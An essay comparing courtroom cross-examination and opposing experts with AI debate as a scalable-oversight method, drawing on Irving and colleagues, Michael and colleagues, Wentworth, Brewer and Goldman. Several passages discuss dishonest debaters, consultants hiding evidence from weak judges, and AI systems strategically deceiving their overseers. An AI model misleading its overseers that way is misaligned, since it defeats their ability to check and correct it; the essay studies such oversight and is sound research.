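# Adversarial cross-examination as a way to surface questions a judge would not ask

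## Judges who do not know what to ask

Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness by the opposing side. Common-law courts use it, along with testimony from rival experts, to test claims that jurors and trial judges cannot easily test themselves. AI researchers have developed a similar procedure, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Both practices are meant to help someone who has to decide whether to believe an expert but knows less than the expert and may not know which question would expose a mistake.

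The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera and a colleague wrote a fictional lawsuit over sexual harassment at work for research on how courts handle scientific evidence. Kovera describes it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In the lawsuit, a social psychologist testifies about her own study of how seeing sexually suggestive material affects the way men behave towards women in a work setting. In one version, the study has no control group, meaning that she never observed comparable men who had not seen the material.

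Suppose she reports that 12 of the 20 men in her study behaved in a sexualised way towards a female colleague after seeing the material. That figure alone can't show what effect the material had, however damning it sounds. The material made no difference if 12 of 20 men would have behaved that way without seeing it, and a large difference if only 3 would have. The study doesn't show which is the case, so a juror who hears only that figure can't know either.

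*Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) examined 829 written questions that jurors submitted in 50 civil trials in Arizona, where court rules entitle them to ask. The jurors asked some good questions. One asked a medical expert what else could have caused the damage, and why those causes were less plausible. Another asked a psychologist what "reasonable psychological probability" meant. A third asked how an engineer could be sure that a man had hit his shoulder without knowing his weight or how he was sitting. Of the 257 questions that jurors addressed to experts, only 15 concerned credentials or experience.

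A juror could put questions like these to the harassment psychologist. Asked what counts as sexually suggestive and how she measured the men's behaviour, she would give her definition and describe her scoring sheet. Asking whether anything else could explain what the men did comes closest to the problem, but she can reply that they were ordinary volunteers and that every session ran the same way. All her answers may be true, and the juror still wouldn't know that there was no second group. The useful question was "What did the men do who hadn't seen the material?", and it occurs most readily to someone who is already thinking about a comparison. Some jurors would think to ask for a comparison. One in Arizona asked an expert how the accident in dispute compared with backing a vehicle into a light pole in a parking lot. But nothing in the procedure makes such a question likely, and many jurors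 never get the chance to ask. In a national survey that Diamond and colleagues cite, judges and lawyers reported that jurors could submit questions in only 15% of state trials and 11% of federal ones.

### A missing fact, a missing concept, an unnoticed omission

The juror's trouble has more than one source, and the sources call for different help.

Sometimes the judge lacks only a fact. Skene (2018), in *Up to the courts*, quotes a trial judge, Judge Rakoff, who asked a forensic examiner for the error rate of the examiner's method. "Zero," the examiner said. Rakoff didn't know the true figure, but he knew enough about error rates to query the answer. He was holding a hearing under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 decision in which the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for screening scientific evidence and gave them a list of things to look into. The Association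 for Psychological Science article summarises the list as the error rate, whether the theory is falsifiable, whether the research has passed peer review and whether the scientific community accepts it. The Court did not mean the list to be complete, and it omits control groups, so a trial judge who worked through it item by item could question the harassment psychologist for an hour and never reach the flaw.

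A missing concept is harder to deal with. *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (Miyake and Norman, 1978) grew out of a research seminar on computing, intended for beginners, in which the beginners asked little and experienced programmers ended up dominating the discussion. Miyake and Norman's explanation was that people need a structure of knowledge both to formulate a question and to interpret the response, and that a novice facing expert material lacks "the proper framework within which to ask questions". A juror who has never met the idea of a control group may still feel uneasy about the 12 men and wonder whether some men behave like that anyway. The juror would find it harder to turn that unease into a precise question, or to judge the reply if the psychologist says that earlier research has already established how men normally behave.

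A judge may also fail to notice an omission at all, even when familiar with the relevant concept. A juror with a psychology degree could define a control group and might still assume that the study had one, because the psychologist spoke of the "effect" of the material and studies of effects usually have one. David Herndon, a federal trial judge in Illinois, said in Judicature that in his experience jurors ask only about evidence that requires clarification. If that is right, testimony that is perfectly clear but wrong will prompt no questions. *Up to the courts* reports a related complaint from critics of forensic testimony, that ordinary jurors generally lack the experience to identify a method's limitations or the common sources of laboratory error. In the debate over delegating research to AI, Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, calls this kind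 of ignorance in the client the main bottleneck.

A judge who lacks a fact needs only an answer, but one who lacks a concept needs some teaching, and one who has not noticed an omission needs someone to point it out. The juror in the harassment case may well need all three.

### The people and the procedures

Here, a *judge* is anyone who must decide which answer is right without having the experts' knowledge. This includes jurors, trial judges, a layperson reading a chatbot's answer, and a weaker AI model assessing a stronger one. An *expert* is a person or an AI system that knows more than the judge about the question and may not report that knowledge truthfully. An expert can mislead without lying, as the harassment psychologist does if she knows that her study had no comparison group and leaves that out.

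Courts give the other side two ways to respond to an expert witness. Its lawyer can cross-examine the expert, but must draw the damaging material from the expert's own answers. It can also call an *opposing expert*, who disputes the first expert's evidence and can explain the problem directly. The Supreme Court relied on both in *Daubert*, reasoning that if a trial judge admitted bad science, cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof would limit its influence on jurors.

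In AI research, *debate* is a procedure in which two experts argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In experiments, researchers usually assign the sides. The *honest debater* argues for the correct answer, and the *dishonest debater* argues for the incorrect one. These labels refer only to the assigned answers, so an honest debater can still misread the evidence or say something false.

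The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the incorrect answer the other half. This even split puts the judge in the same starting position as in a debate, where one of two answers is right, and it means that a judge who trusts every consultant will be right only half the time. It also makes consultancy harsher than ordinary advice, since most advisers are right more often than that. Michael and colleagues present consultancy as a worst case of a common way of training AI models, in which people rate a model's answers and the training rewards the highly rated ones. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound true, whether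 or not they are.

The judge in these procedures can also be a language model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a weaker model questions the consultant or reads the debate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that, outside the laboratory, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a conversation structured like a consultancy. In that case, though, nobody has told the model to defend a wrong answer.

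### One expert and no opponent

A consultant controls both the answers and what gets mentioned, and the judge builds questions out of that material. If the judge asks about something else, the consultant can answer narrowly and wait for the next question. In an experiment where the consultant has read a text and the judge sees only the quotations that the consultant picks, a decisive sentence can stay hidden until the judge asks about it. Michael and colleagues write, "The burden to elicit evidence of the truth is fully on the judge."

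A judge who does not know what to ask can still ask a general question, such as "What are the weaknesses of your study?", but this works best when the expert is honest. The question takes little effort to ask, and an honest expert will answer it properly. An expert with something to hide can mention a harmless weakness, such as the small sample of 20 men, and the judge has no way of knowing that the answer is incomplete.

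A lone questioner does better on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who wants to check an AI model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule must satisfy *J* requirements about speakers and rooms. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model says. With 100 requirements and a single violation, one check has a 1% chance of finding it, and 50 different checks have a 50% chance. The organiser can do this without any insight into where the fault lies, because there is a complete list of what could be wrong and a reliable way to check each item. A juror assessing a psychology experiment has no such list, and drawing one up would take much of the knowledge the juror lacks. Clarifying questions don't fill the gap, because in Zhang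 and colleagues' scheme they can guide later checks but don't count as evidence.

American evidence law makes the same division of labour explicit. Under Rule 705 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Disclosing the Facts or Data Underlying an Expert's Opinion*, an expert may normally state an opinion and give reasons for it without first testifying to the underlying facts or data, though the court may require the expert to disclose them on cross-examination. The Massachusetts Guide to Evidence's *Section 705* (2025) uses the same wording and quotes the explanation that the rule aims to leave inquiry into the basis of the opinion to cross-examination, as an adequate safeguard. In North Carolina, according to the UNC School of Government's *Underlying Facts/Data*, the opposing party can insist on hearing the basis before the opinion only by specifically requesting it. These rules work only if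 an opponent is there to use them. The committee that drafted the federal rule acknowledged that the cross-examiner must also know enough in advance to cross-examine well.

### What an opponent has to accomplish

In the harassment case, if the employer's lawyer cross-examines the psychologist, four things have to happen for the questioning to help the jury.

The lawyer, or an expert working with the lawyer, has to read the study and notice that it has no comparison group for the 12 men. A lawyer with no training in research methods may be hardly more likely than the jurors to notice this. In an AI debate, the opponent usually knows as much as the expert, so it is more likely to find such a flaw, but two copies of one model may overlook the same mistake.

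The lawyer then has to raise the flaw in the study's design. But the lawyer wants to win, and may instead attack the psychologist's fee or a careless remark from an earlier trial if that seems more likely to move the jury.

Next, the jurors have to understand the objection. Hearing that the study "lacked a control group" tells them that something is missing but doesn't explain what a control group is for. A juror who doesn't see why the 12 men need to be compared with anyone has learned only that the two sides disagree, and may ignore the objection or distrust everything either side offers.

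Last, the juror has to judge whether the objection still holds after the expert replies. The psychologist may say that a control group was unnecessary because other researchers have already measured how men behave in ordinary offices. That is a fair defence only if those researchers studied similar men in a similar setting.

Michael and colleagues included several of these failures when they categorized the mistakes judges made in their debates. In some debates, the honest debater left important evidence unused. In others, the judge missed a clear argument, or ended the debate right after changing sides, before anyone could respond to the judge's new reasoning.

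The benefit is lost if any step fails. If, for illustration, each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time when the earlier ones had, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). So an opponent can be good at every step and still leave the judge mistaken in most of the cases where the expert is wrong. The opponent also has a reason to object when the study is sound. In a debate both sides object, and one of them is defending the truth, so the judge gains only if good objections survive the reply more often than bad ones do.

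Supporters and critics of adversarial questioning can accept all of this, but they disagree about how often each of the four things happens. A supporter expects an informed opponent with a reason to win to find most serious flaws and press them in terms a layperson can follow. A critic may grant that the opponent will find the flaw but doubt that the judge can make much use of it, or may expect a fluent expert to persuade the judge to dismiss the objection. Both could be right about different settings, since a lawyer with a week to prepare and an AI model with the same knowledge as its rival may fail at different steps.

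## The case for letting an informed opponent ask

The most developed argument for an opponent comes from AI safety research, where the difficulty is training a system whose answers its trainers can't check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with easier cases. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. Few people could control a robot's motors well enough to show it a backflip, but anyone can watch an attempt and judge it. Other answers have flaws too subtle for a person to see. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, so someone must be free to challenge the objection, and then to challenge that reply. Irving and colleagues proposed letting two AI models continue this exchange until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

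### The debate game

In the debate game, two models see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to overlook the other's mistakes. Training repeats the game many times and reinforces whatever wins. If the training works, a model learns to give answers that would survive a debate, so it can then answer questions without one.

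The proposal depends on the premise that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep the false claim consistent with everything the judge might learn, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They tried this informally with two debaters who could see a photograph and a judge who could not. The judge had to decide whether it showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice, who is honest, says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain that, and eventually the two disagree about one pixel, which Alice reveals.

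According to OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the paper *AI safety via debate*, the honest player tended to win these games. The organisers usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, since people find it hard to invent a detailed lie. Nobody reported a count of wins, though, and an AI model might invent details much faster than a person.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment without human participants. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two programs that could see the whole digit then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance. Judge accuracy rose to 88.9%, even though an image counted as a success only if the honest program won against all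 nine false digits. Accuracy was 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance, so committing to one evidently put it at a disadvantage. But the programs could reveal only true pixels, so the experiment tested the selective use of evidence, whereas a debater arguing in words can also make things up.

Another of their examples shows what a judge can miss. Asked for the best place to go on holiday, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt ready to choose Bali, having forgotten about passports, and then Alaska, not knowing about the expedited service. So the debate ends when one debater concludes that nothing further would change the judge's mind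 and gives up, not when the judge feels confident. This rule guards against a mistake some judges made in Michael and colleagues' debates, which was to stop just after changing sides.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with a related method called amplification. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, an AI model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The basic form works only if the person can think of the right smaller questions. They argue that debate can work even when no human could think of a question that would expose an inconsistency, because the opposing debater has to come up with it. The judge still has to evaluate the answer. This is the main advantage of an opponent for a juror who would never have thought to ask about a control group.

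### Why one disputed point can be enough

Suppose Alice's answer rests on a thousand claims, far more than the judge could check. Her opponent, Bob, knows all of them and wants to win, so he attacks the one he thinks is weakest. If that claim fails, Alice loses, however many of the others are true. If it holds, the judge has some reason to trust the rest, because Bob passed them over. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

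They give the example of counting prime numbers, shown here on a small scale. Alice says that there are 170 primes below 1,000. The true figure is 168, but the judge doesn't know that and has no time to test a thousand numbers. Alice must also say how many of her primes lie below 500. She says 95, which is correct, but this commits her to 75 in the upper half, where there are really 73. Bob says that her count for the upper half is wrong. Alice must then divide that half in the same way, Bob again picks a part where her count is false, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge tests that number, and never has to know where to look. A range a thousand times larger would add only about ten more rounds. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no false half to pick, and the final test would have gone against him.

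Irving and colleagues generalise the example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they take. They imagine a judge whose available time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. When one expert gives this judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as sudoku. When two debaters both play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes counting exactly how many primes lie in an enormous range and working out who can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on its length.

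The holiday question shows how adding an opponent lets a judge settle more questions. A single adviser can show that Alaska is good, but to show that nowhere is better, they would have to go through every other destination. If an opponent knows every destination, wants to win, and still can't name a better one, the judge doesn't need to check them all.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of such a debate the judge has to read. In the method they call cross-examination, Alice writes down every step of her calculation, and Bob either accepts it or gives the location of one step that doesn't follow, without asking any questions. The judge reads the location and checks that step, which combines two inputs into one output. In a calculation of about a million steps, the location takes 20 bits (zeros or ones) to write down and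 the check takes three more, so the judge reads 23 bits out of more than a million. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question.

The proofs rely on conditions that no real debate meets. They assume perfect play, meaning that an honest debater finds the winning reply whenever there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give their debaters unlimited computing power, and leave open whether actual language models would save the judge as much reading. A debater with ordinary limits may suspect that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error because the argument is too large to search. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies. They hope that debaters who play nearly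 perfectly will also be honest, but admit that this is "far from a solid argument".

Irving and colleagues also need debaters of similar strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Using the same model for both sides solves this problem, but they worry that even then, two debaters who have both become honest may get out of practice at catching lies, allowing lies to succeed again. Some conclusions also rest on many pieces of weak evidence, so losing one piece should make only a small difference. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it, but they note that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

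The judge needs some ability too. Irving and colleagues argue that a person can sometimes check a step without understanding its terms. Someone who knows no category theory can conclude that the free functor is unique if they accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and asked whether a debater could hide a flaw in such a step. The juror in the harassment case has a harder task, because no formal rule leads from "there was no second group" to "the 12 men tell you nothing about the material". The juror has to see why the comparison matters. A judge who already believes the false answer may be even harder to persuade. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough.

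### The case from the courtroom

Lawyers came to trust cross-examination through experience rather than theorems. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", in a treatise that Stryker's *Cross-Examination* (1952) quotes at length. Wigmore appealed to the profession's experience, writing that experienced lawyers had probably never doubted the point, though he granted that laypeople, scientists and foreign jurists might find it difficult to appreciate. Experienced lawyers have seen many witnesses back down, but they seldom find out afterwards what really happened, so their confidence is weak evidence that cross-examination leads juries to the truth.

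Stryker, a New York trial lawyer, also quotes James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and historian of criminal law, on who should question a witness. Stephen compared English trials with French ones, in which the parties had to put their questions through the judge. He thought this was like trying to win a fight by giving instructions to a proxy. He argued that the judge might dislike the questioner or not care about the answer, and that a judge who took the leading part in the conflict couldn't also be a neutral umpire.

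An opponent cares about the answer and can follow it up. In the harassment case, the employer's lawyer could ask the psychologist whether her study included any men who had not seen the material. After she said no, the lawyer could ask how many of the 12 would have behaved the same way without it, and she would have to say she didn't know. Two narrow questions in a row are harder to dodge than a juror's general question about weaknesses.

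This works only if the lawyer is good at cross-examination. Stryker quotes a list of the qualities a cross-examiner needs, including a masterful knowledge of the subject and an instinct for a witness's weak point. A skilled lawyer can also do harm. Wigmore conceded that one might "make the truth appear like falsehood", and that contradicting witnesses with their own words can exaggerate the force of the facts. He thought "proper control" could remedy the abuse. With scientific evidence, that would require a trial judge who can tell a fair attack on a study from an unfair one, but many trial judges know little more about research methods than the jurors do.

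Stryker begins by calling the discovery of truth the only legitimate object of a trial, and later writes that persuasion should be the lawyer's sole object in the courtroom. Anyone who defends adversarial trials has to believe that lawyers trying to persuade will together bring out the truth. Irving and colleagues need to believe the same of two models trained only to win.

The US Supreme Court gave opponents a more limited job in *Daubert*. Under an older test, courts admitted scientific evidence only if the relevant scientists generally accepted the method behind it. The Court rejected that as an absolute requirement and told trial judges to examine an expert's principles and methods rather than the conclusions. It left doubtful conclusions from valid principles to cross-examination and contrary evidence. So the Court trusted opponents, but it also expected trial judges to have already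 kept out the worst methods. If a trial judge overlooks a missing control group, the opponent has to show the jury why it matters. Psychologists have since tested on mock jurors whether that works.

### The case from economics

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when someone can make a good decision using information from people who have a stake in the outcome. In their model, the information is verifiable, so the parties can withhold facts but can't fake them. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what there is to disclose and what each party wants may not need competing parties. In the harassment case, such a juror would notice that the psychologist had offered no figures for other men, and would conclude that she had none that helped her. But the juror can conclude this only if they know that a good study would have such figures.

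Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not enough in general when decision-makers lack that knowledge, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for it if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever the decision-maker is about to make a mistake, someone then stands to lose by it and has the evidence to correct it. For example, the employer's expert would gladly show the jury the page of the study that describes who took part.

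Experts on opposite sides of a case may still share some interests. For example, two forensic examiners who earn their living from the same technique may disagree about whether two marks match, but neither gains by telling the jury how often the technique is wrong.

Real experts can't prove everything they say, either. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied speakers who could prove only some of their claims to a listener who knew little about their motives. They found that the listener could still reach the right conclusion with surprisingly little proof if the listener knew that the speakers wanted different decisions, because one of them would always have a reason to correct a mistaken inference.

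Standard theory predicts that a listener will ignore two speakers who can't prove what they say if the listener can't tell which of them to trust. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested that prediction in *Nothing But the Truth?*, using multiple-choice problems from a college entrance test in mathematics. For each problem, they picked two participants to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert gained when the other participants answered correctly, while the second had a conflicting interest. These listeners didn't know which expert was which, and earned or lost 50 cents on each answer.

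Listeners who heard the two experts did better than a control group that worked alone. The improvement came from problems on which both experts told the truth, since listeners took agreement as a sign that an answer was right. When the experts could also exchange reasons, they contradicted each other every time, but the listeners improved further. Agreement can't explain this further gain and the reasons apparently can, which is encouraging for debate. But a participant who has studied school mathematics can check reasons about a school mathematics problem more easily than a juror who has never heard of a control group can check reasons about a scientific study.

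### What an opponent could add

Some invented figures illustrate how much an opponent might help a judge. Suppose the expert is wrong, and a judge working alone asks the decisive question 20% of the time. An opponent finds the flaw 90% of the time and raises it in 90% of those cases, so it comes up 81% of the time. Once the flaw comes up, the judge understands it 70% of the time, and if the judge understands it, the point survives the expert's reply 80% of the time. The judge then correctly rejects the expert's answer in 11% of cases alone (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8) and in 45% with an opponent (0.81 × 0.7 × 0.8). If the judge understands the point only 30% of the time, the figures fall to 5% and 19%.

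In both versions, the opponent makes success about four times as likely, because it changes only how often the flaw comes up. But even with an excellent opponent, a judge who understands 30% of objections still accepts about four out of five wrong answers. The calculation may also overstate how much the opponent helps, because a judge who thinks of the decisive question unprompted probably knows why it matters. If such a judge understood the reply 90% of the time, the success rate without an opponent would be 14%, and the opponent would raise it only to 19%.

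When an opponent is free to object or stay silent, its silence can also be evidence that an answer is right. Imagine 200 answers, half of them right. The opponent makes a convincing objection to 80 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Of the 110 answers that remain, 90 are right, so an answer that draws no objection has an 82% chance of being right, up from 50%. If the opponent catches only 20 of the wrong answers and still objects to 10 right ones, 90 of the remaining 170 are right, and the chance rises only to 53%.

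A strong opponent's silence looks like a weak one's, so a judge can't infer much from it without knowing how often that opponent has caught errors before. Measuring that rate requires a set of answers that someone can check independently.

The opponent must also be free to stay silent. Irving and colleagues let their debaters give the same answer, and in the photograph game a debater who doesn't use a pixel to contest a claim about it in effect admits the claim. Silence is harder to interpret in court, because lawyers have tactical reasons for it. Stryker advises them not to cross-examine a witness who hasn't harmed their side. When a researcher assigns one debater to each answer, both debaters always object, so the judge has to decide from the content of the objections alone.

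## The case that an opponent does not cure the judge's ignorance

To decide between two sets of objections, a judge needs some of the knowledge that he or she lacks. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how a jury could choose between two statements that both rest on experience foreign to its own. He added that an expert is needed in the first place because the jury is not competent to do this. Professional judges have admitted to the same difficulty. When the *Daubert* case returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges described themselves as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

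Hand worries about what a judge can understand. Other critics worry about incentives, because advocates choose their experts and questions to win. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a jury could fail to follow even a perfectly fair opponent, and a juror who followed every word could still hear from a misleading selection of experts.

### A client who can't see what is wrong

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), criticises the idea that AI models could do the research needed to make later models safe. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it must be possible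 in principle. In the analogy, the AI is the expert and the people instructing it are the client. Wentworth thinks most versions of the idea try to improve the expert and do nothing about the client.

Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model produces whatever text would usually follow such a question on the internet, without working out the answer. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. They have ruled out lying without noticing that the answer had nothing to do with the results of the action. Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who favour outsourcing the research would spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

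Finding a better expert does not easily solve the problem, because recognising one takes some expertise. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who argued that a company without taste can't hire a good designer, since it can't judge portfolios, and design awards mostly follow fashion. People who train an AI model by rating its research have the same problem.

The client may also never learn that anything went wrong. People usually improve an unreliable method by trying it and fixing what fails, but they can't fix a failure they don't notice. A juror who wrongly believes the harassment psychologist goes home thinking the trial went well.

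Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applies the argument to shopping. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed AI debate, thinks checking a solution is generally easy, and that this difference in view explains most of their disagreements about AI.

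### Checking and producing

Several commenters on the 2024 post thought it misdescribed Christiano's view. They said the claim that matters is that checking something is easier than producing it, which can be true even when checking is hard. One commenter could tell that a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one. Another said hidden flaws in a refrigerator mattered only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws.

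A published review of Wentworth's earlier post makes a similar reply. The reviewer argues that people can understand many ideas they could never have come up with, and that if they couldn't, a person who had solved alignment would be no more convincing than one who only thought they had. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People reading a large program will miss many subtle bugs, but if a second AI model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

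Wentworth replied to the commenters that one property is enough to cause trouble if safety depends on it and nobody can easily check it. His examples include whether an AI system is strategically deceiving people and whether it will build another AI system. He added that people can delegate the parts of a job that are easy to check, so the hard-to-check parts become the bottleneck. This seems right, and it means the difficulty of checking the hardest part matters more than the average difficulty.

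Checking can even be harder than producing. One commenter observed that programmers often find it easier to write their own code than to check a stranger's, because they can stick to methods they understand. Another commenter, who objected to comparisons with complexity theory, couldn't write down a test for which refrigerator would suit them best, even with unlimited computing power, and couldn't tell whether a supposed proof had made the right assumptions about what they valued. A debate about refrigerators may end with a disputed assumption about the buyer instead of something the judge can test, such as the number that ends the debate about prime numbers.

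### Adding a second expert to Wentworth's examples

Wentworth's client deals with one expert at a time. Suppose a dishonest expert agrees to draw the seven lines, but the client also hears from a rival. The rival could tell the client to draw two perpendicular lines on a sheet of paper and then try to add a third at right angles to both. The client would see the problem within a minute, despite knowing almost no geometry, because the rival supplied both the right question and a way to check the answer.

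The boss who trusted the language model is harder to help. If he asks two debaters whether the model is trying to deceive anyone, the correct answer is no, and he will be just as mistaken after the honest debater wins. He would do better to ask whether he should rely on the model's answer, because then an opponent would have a reason to explain where the answer came from. An opponent can raise questions relevant to the judge's, but somebody still has to choose the judge's question well. In court, the law largely settles what each side must prove, but a client with a poor idea of what they need doesn't have that help.

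Manufacturers can already profit from exposing flaws in their rivals' products. If Wentworth is right about household goods, that competition hasn't cured buyers' ignorance. But it is a poor version of a debate, because two companies whose refrigerators have the same flaw will both keep quiet about it, and a buyer rarely hears one company's criticism and the other's reply together.

An opponent weakens Wentworth's argument most when the client's problem is not knowing what to ask. The reviewer also thinks a form of debate offers the best hope against a deceptive AI expert, though only under favourable assumptions. The client still has to recognise the better expert, but can do so after hearing both instead of before hiring one. If both experts miss a flaw, or the client wrongly dismisses it, nobody learns that the procedure has failed.

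### Whether a novice can judge between experts

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, the legal scholar Scott Brewer (1998) imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. They have heard each other's reasons and remain unconvinced. Someone then proposes that both groups present their arguments to twelve people who aren't mathematicians and let them decide. Brewer doubts that anyone who cared about the truth would trust this method, and thinks many courts do something disturbingly close to it.

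Brewer argues that a person needs to understand the aims and methods of science to have a good reason for believing one scientist over another. Jurors and trial judges mostly lack that understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. He calls their choice "epistemically arbitrary", meaning that they have no adequate grounds for thinking it correct, even if it happens to be. He concludes that verdicts resting heavily on such choices are often legally unjustified as well.

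The philosopher Alvin Goldman is less pessimistic. In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), he calls the statements in an expert's argument "esoteric" if only specialists can assess them and "exoteric" if a novice can check them. A novice has direct justification for a conclusion when they are justified in believing the premises and see that the premises support it. Goldman thinks this is difficult when experts disagree, because many of the premises are esoteric and the experts dispute how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

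In the harassment case, the lack of a second group is exoteric, since the psychologist will admit it if someone asks. The question of whether earlier research on how men normally behave can replace that group is about support, and it is probably esoteric.

A novice can also have indirect justification, by inferring from how the experts argue that one of them knows more. Goldman imagines a dispute in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, while the other offers none. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but can reasonably take the pattern as a sign of greater expertise. Goldman stresses that this sign isn't conclusive, and he gives still less weight to quick, smooth answers, because good debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. He also cites Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy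 where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

This exposes a weakness in Irving and colleagues' comparison of the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can be confident about who won because the rules decide it, whereas the winner of a debate is whoever the judge picks, and the judge may pick a debater who merely had an answer for everything. The comparison is more accurate when the argument comes down to one statement the judge can check, as the proofs about debate require.

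Goldman also considers what a novice can learn when experts agree. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. If an answer had an even chance of being right, this expert's endorsement raises the chance to 67%. If an equally reliable second expert examines the answer independently and also endorses it, the chance rises to 80%. But if the second expert just follows the first, the chance stays at 67%. Goldman shows that the second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The same test applies to an opponent who concedes a point, so a concession from a second copy of the same AI model may add little evidence.

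He thinks past performance may be the novice's best evidence. Most people living in 2000 couldn't check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day could. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right has good reason to trust that person's next one. Jurors seldom have a record like this for an expert witness. Researchers can build one for an AI model on questions with known answers, but they must assume that the model will perform as well on questions nobody can check.

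### How much teaching an opponent can do

Brewer and Goldman both take the novice's ignorance mostly as given, but an opponent can explain what the novice doesn't know. In the harassment case, the opposing expert could tell the jury about a remedy that seems to cure colds in a week, then remind them that most colds clear up in about a week anyway. Many jurors who had never heard of a control group would see the point. The opponent also shows them which piece of science they need, so they don't have to learn the whole subject.

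The reviewer of Wentworth's post suggests training an AI model to make its explanations as useful as possible to its audience, but notes that the trainers would have to trust that a model that explains well on questions they can check also explains well on questions they can't. Debate adds another difficulty, because both sides teach. The psychologist can offer her own lesson about when a study needs a control group, and a juror who learned about control groups ten minutes ago has to decide which lesson applies.

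Wentworth grants that a client who knows somewhat more will usually do better than one who knows less, even if neither is close to being an expert. If the boss in his example had thought about how AI systems can fail without deceiving anyone, he would have been more likely to catch the error, though still not likely enough to rely on. *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process* (Beecher-Monas, 2000) argues that many judges neglect the scientific part of the inquiry that the Supreme Court gave them, and offers a primer to help them with it. If such a primer works, Brewer's argument applies less to trial judges who have studied it than to jurors who hear the subject for the first time from two paid witnesses.

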